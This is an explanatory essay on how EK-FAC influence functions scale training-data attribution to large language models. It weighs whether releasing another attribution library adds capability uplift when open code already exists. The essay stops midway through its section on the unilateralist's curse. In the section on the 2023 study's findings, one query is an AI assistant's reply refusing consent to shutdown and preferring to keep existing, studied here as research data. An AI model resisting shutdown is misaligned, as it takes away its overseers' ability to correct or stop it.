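# The Counterfactual Impact of Publishing Scalable Influence-Function Methods When Open Libraries Already Exist

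## Influence functions and how EK-FAC made them affordable on large models

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a machine-learning model's behavior. One method is the influence function, which uses gradients and curvature to predict how a model's output would change if a single training example counted slightly more or less. Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. For years, researchers used them only on small models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, and several groups have since published open code for similar calculations.

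Developers can use such estimates to pick training data that makes a model more capable, and safety researchers can use them to trace a bad behaviour to the documents behind it. Both groups use the same methods, so a new paper or code release may help either one. How much it adds to what anyone can already download depends a good deal on what the calculation involves and which steps need the most computing resources.

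### From retraining to a formula

An influence function uses calculus to estimate how a training example affected a model, without retraining it. Measuring the effect directly means removing the example, training again and comparing the two models. Doing this for every document in a corpus of a billion would take a billion training runs.

Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss $J$ over $N$ examples, where the loss $L$ measures how badly the model predicts an example. Now give one example, $z_m$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters shift a little, to

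$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta).$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero, gives the direction and speed of the shift:

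$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction of parameter space.

What remains is to connect the shift in parameters to a behaviour. One picks a query, say a prompt and the model's reply to it, and asks how the log-probability of that reply changes. By the chain rule, that change is the gradient of the log-probability times the shift. The log-probability is minus the loss on the query $z_q$, so the two minus signs cancel and the score is

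$$\text{influence}(z_m) = \nabla L(z_q)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z_m),$$

or query gradient times inverse curvature times training gradient. A positive score means that more weight on the example makes the reply more likely. Setting $\epsilon$ to $1/N$ corresponds to adding a second copy of the example and $-1/N$ to deleting it, and because the estimate is linear the two effects have the same size with opposite signs.

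A model with two parameters shows what the middle term, $H^{-1}$, does. Suppose the curvature is $H = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, so the loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second. The query gradient is $(1, 1)$, and two training examples have gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their plain dot products with the query gradient are 2 and 1. Multiplying the training gradients by $H^{-1}$ first gives $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the influence scores are 0.5 and 1, and the ranking reverses. The first example has twice the gradient, but the rest of the data constrains its parameter four times as strongly, so it moves that parameter only half as far as the second example moves the other.

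Curvature also changes the results on real models. When Grosse and colleagues ranked training text for an 810-million-parameter model by plain gradient dot products, the top sequences had no visible relation to the query. When they included curvature, the top sequences shared words with the query.

### What the score means when training has not converged

The derivation assumed a unique minimum and a training run that reached it, but neither assumption holds for large language models. Many parameter settings fit the data equally well, which can make $H$ non-invertible, and developers stop training long before the loss reaches a minimum, so the loss still curves downwards in some directions. Consistent with this, earlier studies had found that influence scores on neural networks matched actual retraining poorly.

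Grosse and colleagues follow a reinterpretation that Juhan Bae and co-authors proposed in 2022. The score, on this view, approximates the response of a different objective, the proximal Bregman objective:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta^s,x_i)\big) + \epsilon\,L(z_m,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

$\theta^s$ is the parameters at which training happened to stop, and $h(\theta, x_i)$ is the model's output on input $x_i$. The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs on the training data, the middle term rewards a better fit to the chosen example, and the last term penalises changes in the parameters. The score therefore measures how the model's result on the query changes when the finished model is adjusted to fit this one example better while disturbing everything else as little as possible. This local quantity differs considerably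 from what would have happened without the document. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge the gap and test only how well their scores match the local quantity, not how well that quantity matches what happens in training.

For this objective, the derivation replaces $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton Hessian. $G$ keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs and drops the curvature that arises because the outputs are nonlinear in the parameters. $G$ has no negative curvature, so adding the positive constant $\lambda$ along the diagonal, which is called damping, guarantees an inverse. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) still treats using the damped Gauss–Newton Hessian as standard practice.

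The choice of damping can change which training example scores higher. In the two-parameter example, Grosse and colleagues' rule (a tenth of the mean eigenvalue) gives $\lambda = 0.25$ and scores of 0.47 and 0.80. The scores tie at $\lambda = 2$. Above that, the first example leads again, because heavy damping outweighs the curvature and makes the score nearly proportional to a plain dot product.

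### Two costs

A model with $p$ parameters has a curvature matrix with $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the matrix has about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, too many to store.

Before 2023, researchers avoided building the matrix by using iterative solvers, usually LiSSA. LiSSA starts from the query gradient and repeatedly corrects it with curvature estimates from small batches of data until the result settles near the product of the inverse matrix and the gradient. Each pass takes at least as much compute as calculating a gradient, an accurate answer often takes thousands of passes, and the procedure must be repeated for every query. By 2023, the largest models to which anyone had applied influence functions were vision transformers with 300 million parameters. In 2025, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for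 Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues) reported that LiSSA and a related solver still gave no usable estimates in a practical amount of time.

The second bottleneck, separate from curvature, is that the formula needs the gradient of every candidate training example. Computing those gradients for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining did, and a naive implementation would repeat that work for each query.

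### How K-FAC and EK-FAC shrink the curvature

James Martens and Roger Grosse devised K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) in 2015 to speed up training. It makes two simplifications.

The first approximation ignores all curvature between different layers. The giant matrix becomes a series of blocks along the diagonal, one per weight matrix, and each block can be inverted separately. This helps a lot but is not nearly enough. A layer with 4096 inputs and 4096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so its block has 16.8 million squared, or $2.8 \times 10^{14}$, entries. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) also explains that a further approximation is needed because a single layer's block is already too large to store or invert.

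The second simplification exploits the way a layer's gradient arises. For one token, the gradient of each weight is the product of two numbers, the activation that came in through that weight and the gradient at the output it feeds. Write $a$ for the vector of incoming activations and $s$ for the vector of output gradients. The exact block is then the average of $aa^\top \otimes ss^\top$ over the data, where $\otimes$, the Kronecker product, builds a large matrix by multiplying every entry of one small matrix by the whole of another. K-FAC assumes that activations and output gradients vary independently, which allows it to average the two separately:

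$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes ss^\top\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[ss^\top\big] = A \otimes S.$$

$A$ and $S$ are each 4096 by 4096, so together they have about 34 million entries, roughly eight million times fewer than the full block. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so inverting $A$ and $S$ separately avoids the impossible task of inverting the full block directly. The output gradients must be computed using labels sampled from the model's own predictions, because the actual next tokens in the training text would yield a different and less suitable matrix.

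The independence assumption throws information away. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, give an example: if parameters that rarely activate also rarely receive large gradients, K-FAC cannot represent it. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version that Thomas George and co-authors published in 2018, repairs part of the damage. Every curvature matrix has a set of special directions, its eigenvectors, and along each of them the curvature is a single number, the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of $A \otimes S$ are combinations of those of $A$ and those of $S$, which are cheap to find. K-FAC takes the eigenvalue of each combination to be the product of the two separate eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps the directions and goes back to the data to measure the curvature along each one, as the average squared gradient in that direction:

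$$\Lambda_{ii} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big((Q_A \otimes Q_S)^\top g\big)_i^2\Big],$$

where $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ hold the eigenvectors and $g$ is the layer's gradient under sampled labels. The measurement takes one more pass over the data used for fitting.

Damping now adds almost no computation. One applies the damped inverse to a query gradient by rotating the gradient into the eigenbasis, dividing each component by its corrected eigenvalue plus $\lambda$, and rotating back. A few matrix multiplications replace thousands of solver passes, and the compute-intensive fitting happens once per model, however many queries follow.

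For the 4096 by 4096 layer the bookkeeping comes out as follows, at four bytes per entry.

| Stored object | Entries | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's own weights | 17 million | 67 MB |
| Full curvature block | $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ | 1.1 million GB |
| K-FAC: two factors | 34 million | 134 MB |
| EK-FAC: two eigenvector matrices and one corrected eigenvalue per weight | 50 million | 201 MB |

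So EK-FAC needs about three times the memory of the layer it describes, and more when the layer's input and output sizes differ. This is demanding but feasible for a large model. To save more memory, Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the multilayer perceptrons, which hold most of a transformer's parameters. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they also split each factor into two blocks.

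K-FAC was designed for networks that use each weight once per example, but a transformer applies the same weights to every token in a sequence. Grosse and colleagues fitted $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, then measured the corrected eigenvalues on gradients summed over the sequence. This gives the correct curvature along each chosen direction, even where the directions themselves are only approximate.

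### How accurate the scores are

Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the local target described above. On small regression and image datasets, they optimised the proximal objective accurately; on the 810-million-parameter language model, they approximated it with a large number of ordinary training steps. They then correlated the true responses to 500 training examples with the predictions of EK-FAC, LiSSA and the plain gradient dot product. EK-FAC and LiSSA both beat the dot product, and EK-FAC roughly matched LiSSA in at most a tenth of the time, including the time spent fitting. EK-FAC's accuracy on models larger than 810 million parameters is extrapolated from these tests.

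A harder test compares the scores with actual retraining, and the usual yardstick is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). One draws many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and trains a model on every subset, ideally several times with different random seeds to average out luck. For each subset the attribution method predicts the outcome on a query by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and measured outcomes across subsets, averaged over queries:

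$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{\textstyle\sum_{z\in S_j}\text{score}(z)\big\}_{j=1}^{K},\;\big\{\text{measured}(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{K}\Big).$$

A value of 1 means the method ranks every subset correctly, and 0 means its ranking is no better than chance. Because the score depends only on ranks, a method can score well and still misjudge the size of every effect.

The LDS takes a lot of compute to measure. Hong and colleagues trained 5,000 networks for each setting they studied, which was feasible because the networks were tiny and the dataset had only 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each eight pixels by eight, with 1,617 used for training. At that scale they could also compute the exact curvature and measure how much each approximation lowered the score. More accurate curvature gave better attribution. The exact Hessian scored highest, closely followed by Gauss–Newton, then Gauss–Newton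 without cross-layer terms, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC.

In eight-layer networks after only ten passes over the data, replacing the Hessian with Gauss–Newton caused about 72 per cent of the total drop in LDS, though it added under 4 per cent of the total approximation error. After a thousand passes, it caused only 5 per cent of the drop. Language models typically see most of their training text only once or a few times, so this replacement, which all large-scale implementations use without question, may lower their LDS substantially too. The networks tested were digit classifiers, which are weak evidence for this, and Hong and colleagues caution against applying their results to transformers.

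Evidence from language models is less favorable to EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained matching models on the same corpus minus every sentence that contained a given grammatical construction or fact. Where only the full model had learned the construction or fact, they tested whether influence scores pointed to the removed sentences. On average the top-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact. The eigenvalue correction brought no clear improvement over K-FAC, and they left it out of their main experiments. However, they had compressed the gradients before fitting K-FAC, and they measured retrieval instead of LDS, so this does not flatly contradict the digit results, and how much the correction helps on language models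 remains open.

### Searching the training data

Once EK-FAC had made the curvature calculation manageable, computing the gradients of the training examples took the most compute. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this. One was to filter candidates by TF-IDF, an old search-engine technique that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. They computed influence only for the 10,000 sequences that scored highest for each query. This saves compute but biases the results, because a passage that expresses the same idea in other words is filtered out before its influence is computed.

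The other remedy was query batching. A training gradient does not depend on the query, so it can be computed once and compared with many queries. This takes a lot of memory, because each prepared query gradient is as large as the parameters it covers. Grosse and colleagues found that a rank-32 approximation of each gradient matrix changed the scores very little and let them hold hundreds of queries in memory at once. They doubted that gradient projection, which shrinks every gradient to a short vector, would work as well. For most queries, they estimated that scanning about 5 million random sequences would find as many highly influential ones as the TF-IDF filter did, and they scanned at least 10 million. Ten million sequences of 512 tokens contain about 5 billion tokens, a fraction of the corpus, so they may well have missed stronger examples.

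### What the 2023 study found

The study covered four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Its most consistent finding was that the most influential training sequences were related to the query more abstractly in larger models. One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to go on existing. For the smallest model, the most influential sequences merely shared phrases with the query, such as "continue existing", and one dealt with Israeli coalition politics. For the largest, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a crew takes leave of Hal, the ship's computer, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. For a word problem about selling clips, the small model's top sequence was a legal document about clips on an elevator, while the large model's top sequences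 were worked solutions to mathematical problems.

The same pattern appeared across languages. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same sequences again. The sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with each increase in model size.

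Grosse and colleagues selected these examples. They screened out some high-scoring sequences that looked irrelevant and owed their whole score to a few tokens, without knowing whether these were errors of the method or real effects. They also hired crowdworkers to read the top sequences for seven queries, and the crowdworkers judged most of them relevant. At every model size, a sequence naming George Washington influenced a question about the first president if the description came before the name, but the influence was close to zero if the order was reversed.

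The distribution of influence matters more than individual examples to anyone hoping to edit a model by editing its data. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the positive influence, depending on the query. Influence was concentrated, but each sequence contributed little. Across the eight queries whose distributions Grosse and colleagues plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence reached a score of 1, the level at which an extra copy would make the whole reply about 2.7 times as likely. Apart from famous quotations, they found no clear case of a reply copied from one source. They analysed only pretrained models, while much of what users see in a chatbot comes from later fine-tuning.

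### What outsiders received

The paper described the method in full, including the equations, the damping rule, the memory-saving approximations and the complete list of queries. Anthropic's accompanying post, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), included no code. Anthropic did not release the research models it used or their pretraining corpus, so outsiders could reimplement the method but could not repeat the experiment.

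Reimplementing the 2023 method took skill more than secret knowledge. K-FAC had been in the open literature for eight years and EK-FAC for five. The new contributions were their use for influence functions, the batching of queries and the demonstration that the method worked at 52 billion parameters. Others moved quickly to adopt it. In an explainer on the paper, appliedAI, a German organisation that maintains the data-valuation library pyDVL, announced that EK-FAC would soon join the library. Bao and colleagues, at Zhejiang University, wrote their own version and extended it to trace a fine-tuned model's answers back to its pretraining data. Their paper also gives a consistent form of the equations, which a programmer would have needed because the transposes in the 2023 paper's EK-FAC formulas do not agree with one another. Code that followed those formulas literally would rotate gradients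 the wrong way. Kronfluence, an open library for EK-FAC influence functions, later supplied working code, which settles errors of this kind.

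## What counterfactual impact means for a publication

The counterfactual impact of a release is the difference between the world with the release and the world that would have existed without it. If a group doesn't publish a new influence-function library, K-FAC, EK-FAC, the 2023 paper and Kronfluence all stay public, and other researchers keep writing code. The library's impact is only what it would add beyond this existing work and what others would build anyway.

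A publication's total contribution is usually much larger than its counterfactual impact. Suppose a thousand developers run a new library, and 990 of them would otherwise have run an older one with the same results. The library's total contribution covers all thousand, but its counterfactual impact covers only ten. Novelty is also a different measure, because it depends on how a release differs from earlier publications, not on what readers do with it. A new estimator changes nothing if nobody runs it. The consistent EK-FAC equations that Bao and colleagues published were hardly novel, but they could keep a programmer from rotating gradients the wrong way. Citation counts are a poor guide too, since someone choosing between two equivalent libraries cites whichever one she used.

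In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) explains why dividing up the credit leads to bad decisions. His chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" begins with a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft, who can all be saved if four people stand on a platform to raise the lift. Four volunteers are ready, and a fifth person could either join them or go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. If all five split the credit, joining counts as saving twenty lives, which is more than ten, but the four volunteers would have saved the miners anyway, and the ten other people would die. Parfit then changes the case so that only four people are available, and one of them could save fifty lives elsewhere. An equal share of the credit is now twenty-five lives, which is less than fifty, but if that person leaves, all the miners die.

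Parfit measures an act's benefit by how much better off people end up than if the agent had acted otherwise, rather than by the agent's share of the total. If a rescue needs four volunteers to save a hundred lives, the fourth volunteer contributes a hundred lives and a fifth contributes nothing. By the same test, even a library that half the field uses may have no impact, while a group that supplies one missing piece may have more impact than any fair division of credit would give it.

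### The parts of a release

A paper with code makes several things public, and each has its own substitutes. According to Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, the people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, good enough to apply the knowledge but not good enough to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. An insight matters most to experts who had almost reached it. Code matters most to less expert users, because experts can rewrite it from the paper, and trained weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train a model.

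The idea behind an attribution method is often the easiest part to share. "Use EK-FAC for the curvature and batch the queries" fits in a sentence, and a competent team can work out much of the rest. Proof that the idea works at scale is a separate contribution, and it can be stated even more briefly. Once Grosse and colleagues had reported results at 52 billion parameters, any laboratory with enough hardware knew that the method could work at that size, which may have been more useful to it than the equations.

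Settings and failure reports spare readers the experiments behind them. Examples of useful settings are the damping rule and the rank-32 approximation of query gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues also report that the eigenvalue correction brought no clear improvement in their tests, which could save another team from building it. The lead time of a code release, meaning how much sooner users gain an ability than they otherwise would, depends on how long readers would need to write their own code. Finally, public attention can bring a method to people who could have used it all along but had not heard of it. In the related debate over publishing interpretability research, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* grades publication by readership, from private documents to conference papers.

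Anthropic's 2023 release included everything on this list except code. A library that later implemented the same method could therefore add code and perhaps attention, but not the idea or the proof. So the claim that "this is already public" may be true of one part of a release and false of another.

### A sum over user groups

To estimate uplift, one can divide users into groups and multiply three numbers for each group:

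$$U = \sum_g s_g \times b_g \times t_g.$$

Here $s_g$ is the share of the group, weighted by compute use, that lacks a substitute, which may be a public library, private code or a different method that does the same job. $b_g$ is what the group would gain per month if the whole group went from having no such method to using the released one. The lead time in months, $t_g$, ends when the users would have written, bought or downloaded an equivalent anyway.

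All the numbers in the following example are invented. The gain is the compute saved through better data selection, and the comparison is between frontier laboratories (the companies that train the largest models) and everyone else.

| | Frontier laboratories | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spent per month | 100 units | 1 unit |
| Saving from better data | 1% | 1% |
| Gain per month if all lacked the method | 1 unit | 0.01 units |
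| Share lacking a substitute | 10% | 60% |
| Lead time | 3 months | 9 months |
| Uplift | 0.3 units | 0.054 units |

The total is 0.354 units. Crediting the release with everything that both groups saved by using it for a year would give 12.12 units, about 34 times as much.

Frontier laboratories account for 85 per cent of the uplift, although nine-tenths of them, by compute, gain nothing. Each percentage point added to the share of frontier laboratories without a substitute raises the uplift by 0.03 units. Raising that share among other developers from 60 to 100 per cent adds only 0.036. An error of just over one point in the frontier share therefore changes the estimate as much as an error of forty points in the other developers' share. Frontier laboratories contribute more of the uplift than other developers unless their share without a substitute falls below 1.8 per cent.

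Because the terms multiply, doubling the frontier laboratories' lead time or saving would also double their uplift. Experiments can narrow down the saving, and past replications give some idea of the lead time, but outsiders can see little of a laboratory's private tools. The share of frontier compute without a substitute is therefore the most important unknown, and probably the hardest to learn.

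The share of laboratories without the method can also change only in large steps. If there were five laboratories of equal size, the true share could be zero or 20 per cent, but not 10. A figure of 10 per cent would then mean roughly even odds that one of the five lacks the method, with an uplift of 0.6 units if one does and none if all have it. It would be wrong to treat the likelier outcome as certain and ignore the rest. The third mistake Parfit describes is ignoring small chances when the stakes are high. His example is a nuclear engineer who dismisses a one-in-a-million daily chance of catastrophe in each of many components.

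Which group matters more also depends on what one is worried about. For the frontier laboratories, 0.3 units is about two hours of their combined computing, while for the other developers, 0.054 units is more than a day and a half of theirs. The absolute figure is more relevant to concerns about the most capable models, and the relative figure is more relevant to concerns about how many developers can build a decent model.

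The sum excludes benefits after the lead time ends, although a release may prompt follow-up work that would never have happened otherwise. It also treats a user as either having a substitute or not. Where the older tool partly meets the need, $b_g$ should be the gain over that tool.

### The no-uplift argument

The case that another release adds nothing has four premises:

1. Public code already does the same.
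2. Those able to gain capability from the release already have it.
3. Others would soon supply it.
4. The gain is small anyway.

Each premise sets part of the product close to zero. Public code and private code both reduce the share without a substitute, a rival's coming release shortens the lead time, and a small effect on models reduces the gain per month. Because one zero makes the whole product zero, the conclusion still follows if any one of the four premises fails, provided that another holds in full. A method may go beyond every public library and still add nothing for laboratories that built it privately last year. A capable laboratory's lack of its own code hardly matters if it can download an equivalent. The absence of a rival release makes no difference where the public tools are already adequate. A large gain from data selection adds no impact if everybody who could use it already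 has the tools.

The argument looks very strong because it treats its premises as simply true, but in practice each is true only to a degree. The three frontier entries in the table are "nearly all laboratories have it", "someone will publish within months" and "it saves only 1 per cent", and they multiply to 0.3 units. Whether that is negligible depends on the scale of the spending, since 1 per cent of the invented figure for frontier compute equals everything the other developers spend in a month.

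The premises also tend to fail together. If a method goes beyond public code, fewer laboratories are likely to have built it already, and rivals will probably take longer to match it. But a larger gain also makes private development more likely, because well-funded laboratories have the most reason to build a method when it saves a great deal of compute. Publishing a modest improvement that nobody has built yet may therefore bring more uplift than publishing a much larger one that several teams are racing to finish.

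Different premises can cover different groups. The conclusion needs at least one term near zero for each group, and the reason might be private code for the frontier laboratories and public code for small developers. But then evidence about one group doesn't support the conclusion for the other. For example, a laboratory with hundreds of engineers could write its own EK-FAC, but that is no reason to think a university group could.

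### The same for whom?

People who assess the release of open models have had to decide what counts as "already available". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examines models whose weights anyone can download. Its test is for marginal risk, the additional risk that such a model creates compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. An assessor first names the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model. She then looks for evidence of additional risk, asks how easily new defences could meet it, and states her assumptions.

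Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They add that those six are insufficient to show a higher risk, though not necessarily wrong. They then worked through two cases. For automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the open models too. They also knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with those models.

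They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexualised images made without the subject's consent, even though Photoshop had long made such images possible. People can fine-tune open models on images of a particular person, and once somebody shares the resulting model, others can use it without any skill.

The Photoshop comparison bears on the premise that public code already does the same thing, because two tools can have the same output and very different users. A library that only repackages a published method to run on one graphics card with three lines of code contains no new idea, and it may save an expert only an afternoon of work. But the older library was not a substitute for people who could not have set it up.

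Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot weigh benefits against risks and covers only known threats. The test has also had little effect on practice. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives. It adds that a comparison on the day of release cannot settle how much harm will follow, because people modify models after downloading them. The same limit applies to attribution code, since a library that only matches its predecessors at launch may become the one that people extend.

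A deeper difficulty is that the baseline moves. Every release becomes part of what is "already available" when somebody considers the next one.

### Two releases on the same day

Suppose two laboratories independently publish equivalent code at the same time. If one had not published, users would have downloaded the other's code and lost nothing, so by the plain comparison each release has zero impact. But if neither had published, nobody would have had the code, so the two releases together have an impact of 0.354 units, using the invented numbers above.

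In Parfit's version, two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither man made a difference given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit still compares what happened with what would have happened without the act, but he denies that this is the only test. An act can also be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

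This last condition excludes bystanders and also separates two situations that look alike. Parfit describes a man who tricks a victim into drinking poison. Someone else, knowing that the victim is about to die in pain, kills him painlessly because this is the only way to save another person's life. The poisoner alone is responsible for the death, since the second man would not have acted without the poison. Similarly, if one laboratory released its code only because the other had already done so, the set has one member, but it has two if both would have released their code regardless.

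Parfit himself supplies a good reply on behalf of the no-uplift argument. A thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty, wounded men. Another person arrives with a pint, but the cart is full, so adding hers would only send a pint down the drain. Parfit says she has no moral reason to add it, because she knows the group is already large enough. He is writing about benefits, but the reasoning seems to carry over to harms. A group that publishes the tenth implementation of a method, for users who already run the other nine, is in the same position as the person with the extra pint and, unlike the two laboratories on the same morning, knows it.

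When two laboratories release similar code simultaneously, each release can have zero counterfactual impact even if the two together have some. If the laboratories could have agreed on what to do, it is better to assess the releases as a pair, which also means crediting them jointly with whatever safety researchers gain from the code. This does not refute the no-uplift argument where open libraries already exist.

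### A series of small steps

Open releases more often arrive one after another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five groups in turn each cut the compute needed for an attribution run to a third. Together they reduce it by a factor of $3^5 = 243$, so a run that needed 243 units of compute now needs 1, and a developer with only 2 units can do a run that was far beyond her reach. Yet each group could truthfully have defended its release by saying that it improved on public code only threefold and that somebody else would soon have found the same step.

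Comparing each release with the one before it is a sound part of this reasoning. The cost per run falls from 243 units to 81, 27, 9, 3 and 1, which gives savings of 162, 54, 18, 6 and 2 units. These add up to the whole fall of 242, as long as nobody rounds a small saving down to zero. The importance of a step also depends on what one measures. The last cut accounts for under 1 per cent of the money saved per run, but it is the only one that brings the method within the 2-unit budget.

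The main loss comes from the excuse that others would have done the work. Suppose each of the five steps would have appeared a month later without the group that published it. Each group then has a lead time of one month, for a total of five months. But the "somebody else" who would have published a step is often another of the five groups, reasoning in the same way. If all five had held back, the 243-fold cut might have taken years. Adding up the one-month figures therefore greatly understates the groups' combined effect, even though each figure is correct.

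Critics of marginal risk have made a similar objection about AI models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, October 2025) found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred in their safety frameworks to risk relative to competitors' models. The usual justification is that strict safeguards achieve little once a rival has released a similar model without them. Williams and colleagues answer that small increases in risk can build up unnoticed, which they call a "boiling frog" effect. They also doubt that total risk stays level in the meantime, because it may grow with the number of users and because people can combine two models to do things that neither allows alone. People could combine attribution tools in the same way, using one library for gradients that take little compute and another for better curvature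 estimates.

*Marginal risk is BS* adds that a developer can keep each increase in risk small by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1 per cent in a month, the total rises by 10 per cent. To remedy this, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* proposes that developers state whether they compare a model with the world before modern AI (say, the technology of 2023) or with the riskiest models already available.

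A fixed baseline shows how the reductions accumulate, but it is a poor way to judge a single group. Measured against the original cost, the fifth group in the example would be responsible for the full 243-fold cut, although holding back would only have left the cost at 3 units instead of 1. To prevent the rest of the cut, it would have had to persuade the other four groups to hold back too. The accumulation objection is therefore strongest against those who control a whole series, such as a funder, a journal, or a laboratory that publishes all five steps itself.

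Parfit has a case for each situation. In the first, each of a thousand torturers has his own victim and turns a switch a thousand times. The victim cannot feel any one turn but ends the day in severe pain. Nobody would accept the defence that no single turn hurt. A laboratory with five releases of its own is in the same position as these torturers. In the second case, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims, so no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit holds that each still acts as wrongly as before, because he knows that he belongs to a group who together cause great suffering.

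Parfit also considers a torturer who acts alone, adding one turn on a day when his victims are already in about as much pain from natural causes as five hundred turns would cause. This is perhaps the closest match to one more release when libraries already exist, and it is the case Parfit is least sure about. He is inclined to think the torturer acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree.

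### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether people who might misuse a piece of knowledge would get it without the publication, which they call "counterfactual possession". Misusers might discover the knowledge themselves, get it from one another, or get it from another research group's publication. Shevlane and Dafoe count the first two but not the third, so researchers can't excuse a publication by saying that another group would have published the same thing. They also reject the argument that a paper adds only a little to what is already in print. They say a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

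Under this rule, the no-uplift argument can't rely on the premise that others would soon supply the method, and its appeal to existing public code is weaker. It can still rely on the premise that some actors already have the method privately, provided it doesn't consider only the most capable actors. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against doing so because less capable actors are more numerous and gain more. For example, a state with its own researchers may not need a paper on text generation, but many other groups do.

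In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the larger versions, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a copy to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that withholding the model was futile. They showed that two capable students could copy it, but publishing the copy also gave the model to people who could not have built it themselves, and so helped make withholding it futile, as they had predicted.

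The rule identifies a good policy for the whole field, but it doesn't tell us what happens if only one group follows it. That is a serious weakness when the question is what one more release adds. If the rest of the field keeps publishing, a group that holds back loses all the good its release would have done and gains only a delay, though the extra lead time may be worth having.

Shevlane and Dafoe write mainly about deliberate misuse and set aside the general benefits of open science. A company that uses influence scores to choose better training data is not misusing anything, so Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning applies to this case only if one already thinks that faster progress in AI capabilities is itself harmful.

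It seems better, then, to keep the premise that others would supply the work, but to require anyone who uses it to estimate how soon. "Someone will publish this" has no definite meaning until the speaker says who and roughly when. A rival preprint due next month implies a very different lead time from a vague sense that others have the same idea.

### When several groups hold the same result

A further reason for caution applies even when every group means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who could each take an action alone, such as publishing a discovery. Each person makes their own estimate of the action's value to everyone and acts if the estimate is positive. The action is therefore taken whenever the most optimistic person favours it, however many others are against it.

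Let the true value be $V^*$, which is negative, and let each of $N$ people make an independent error with cumulative distribution $F$. One person judges correctly that the step is harmful with probability $F(-V^*)$, so the chance that at least one gets it wrong is

$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N.$$

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one estimate is positive is 16 per cent with one person, about half with four and 82 per cent with ten. The chance rises even though no one in the model is selfish or biased, because each additional person might be too hopeful.

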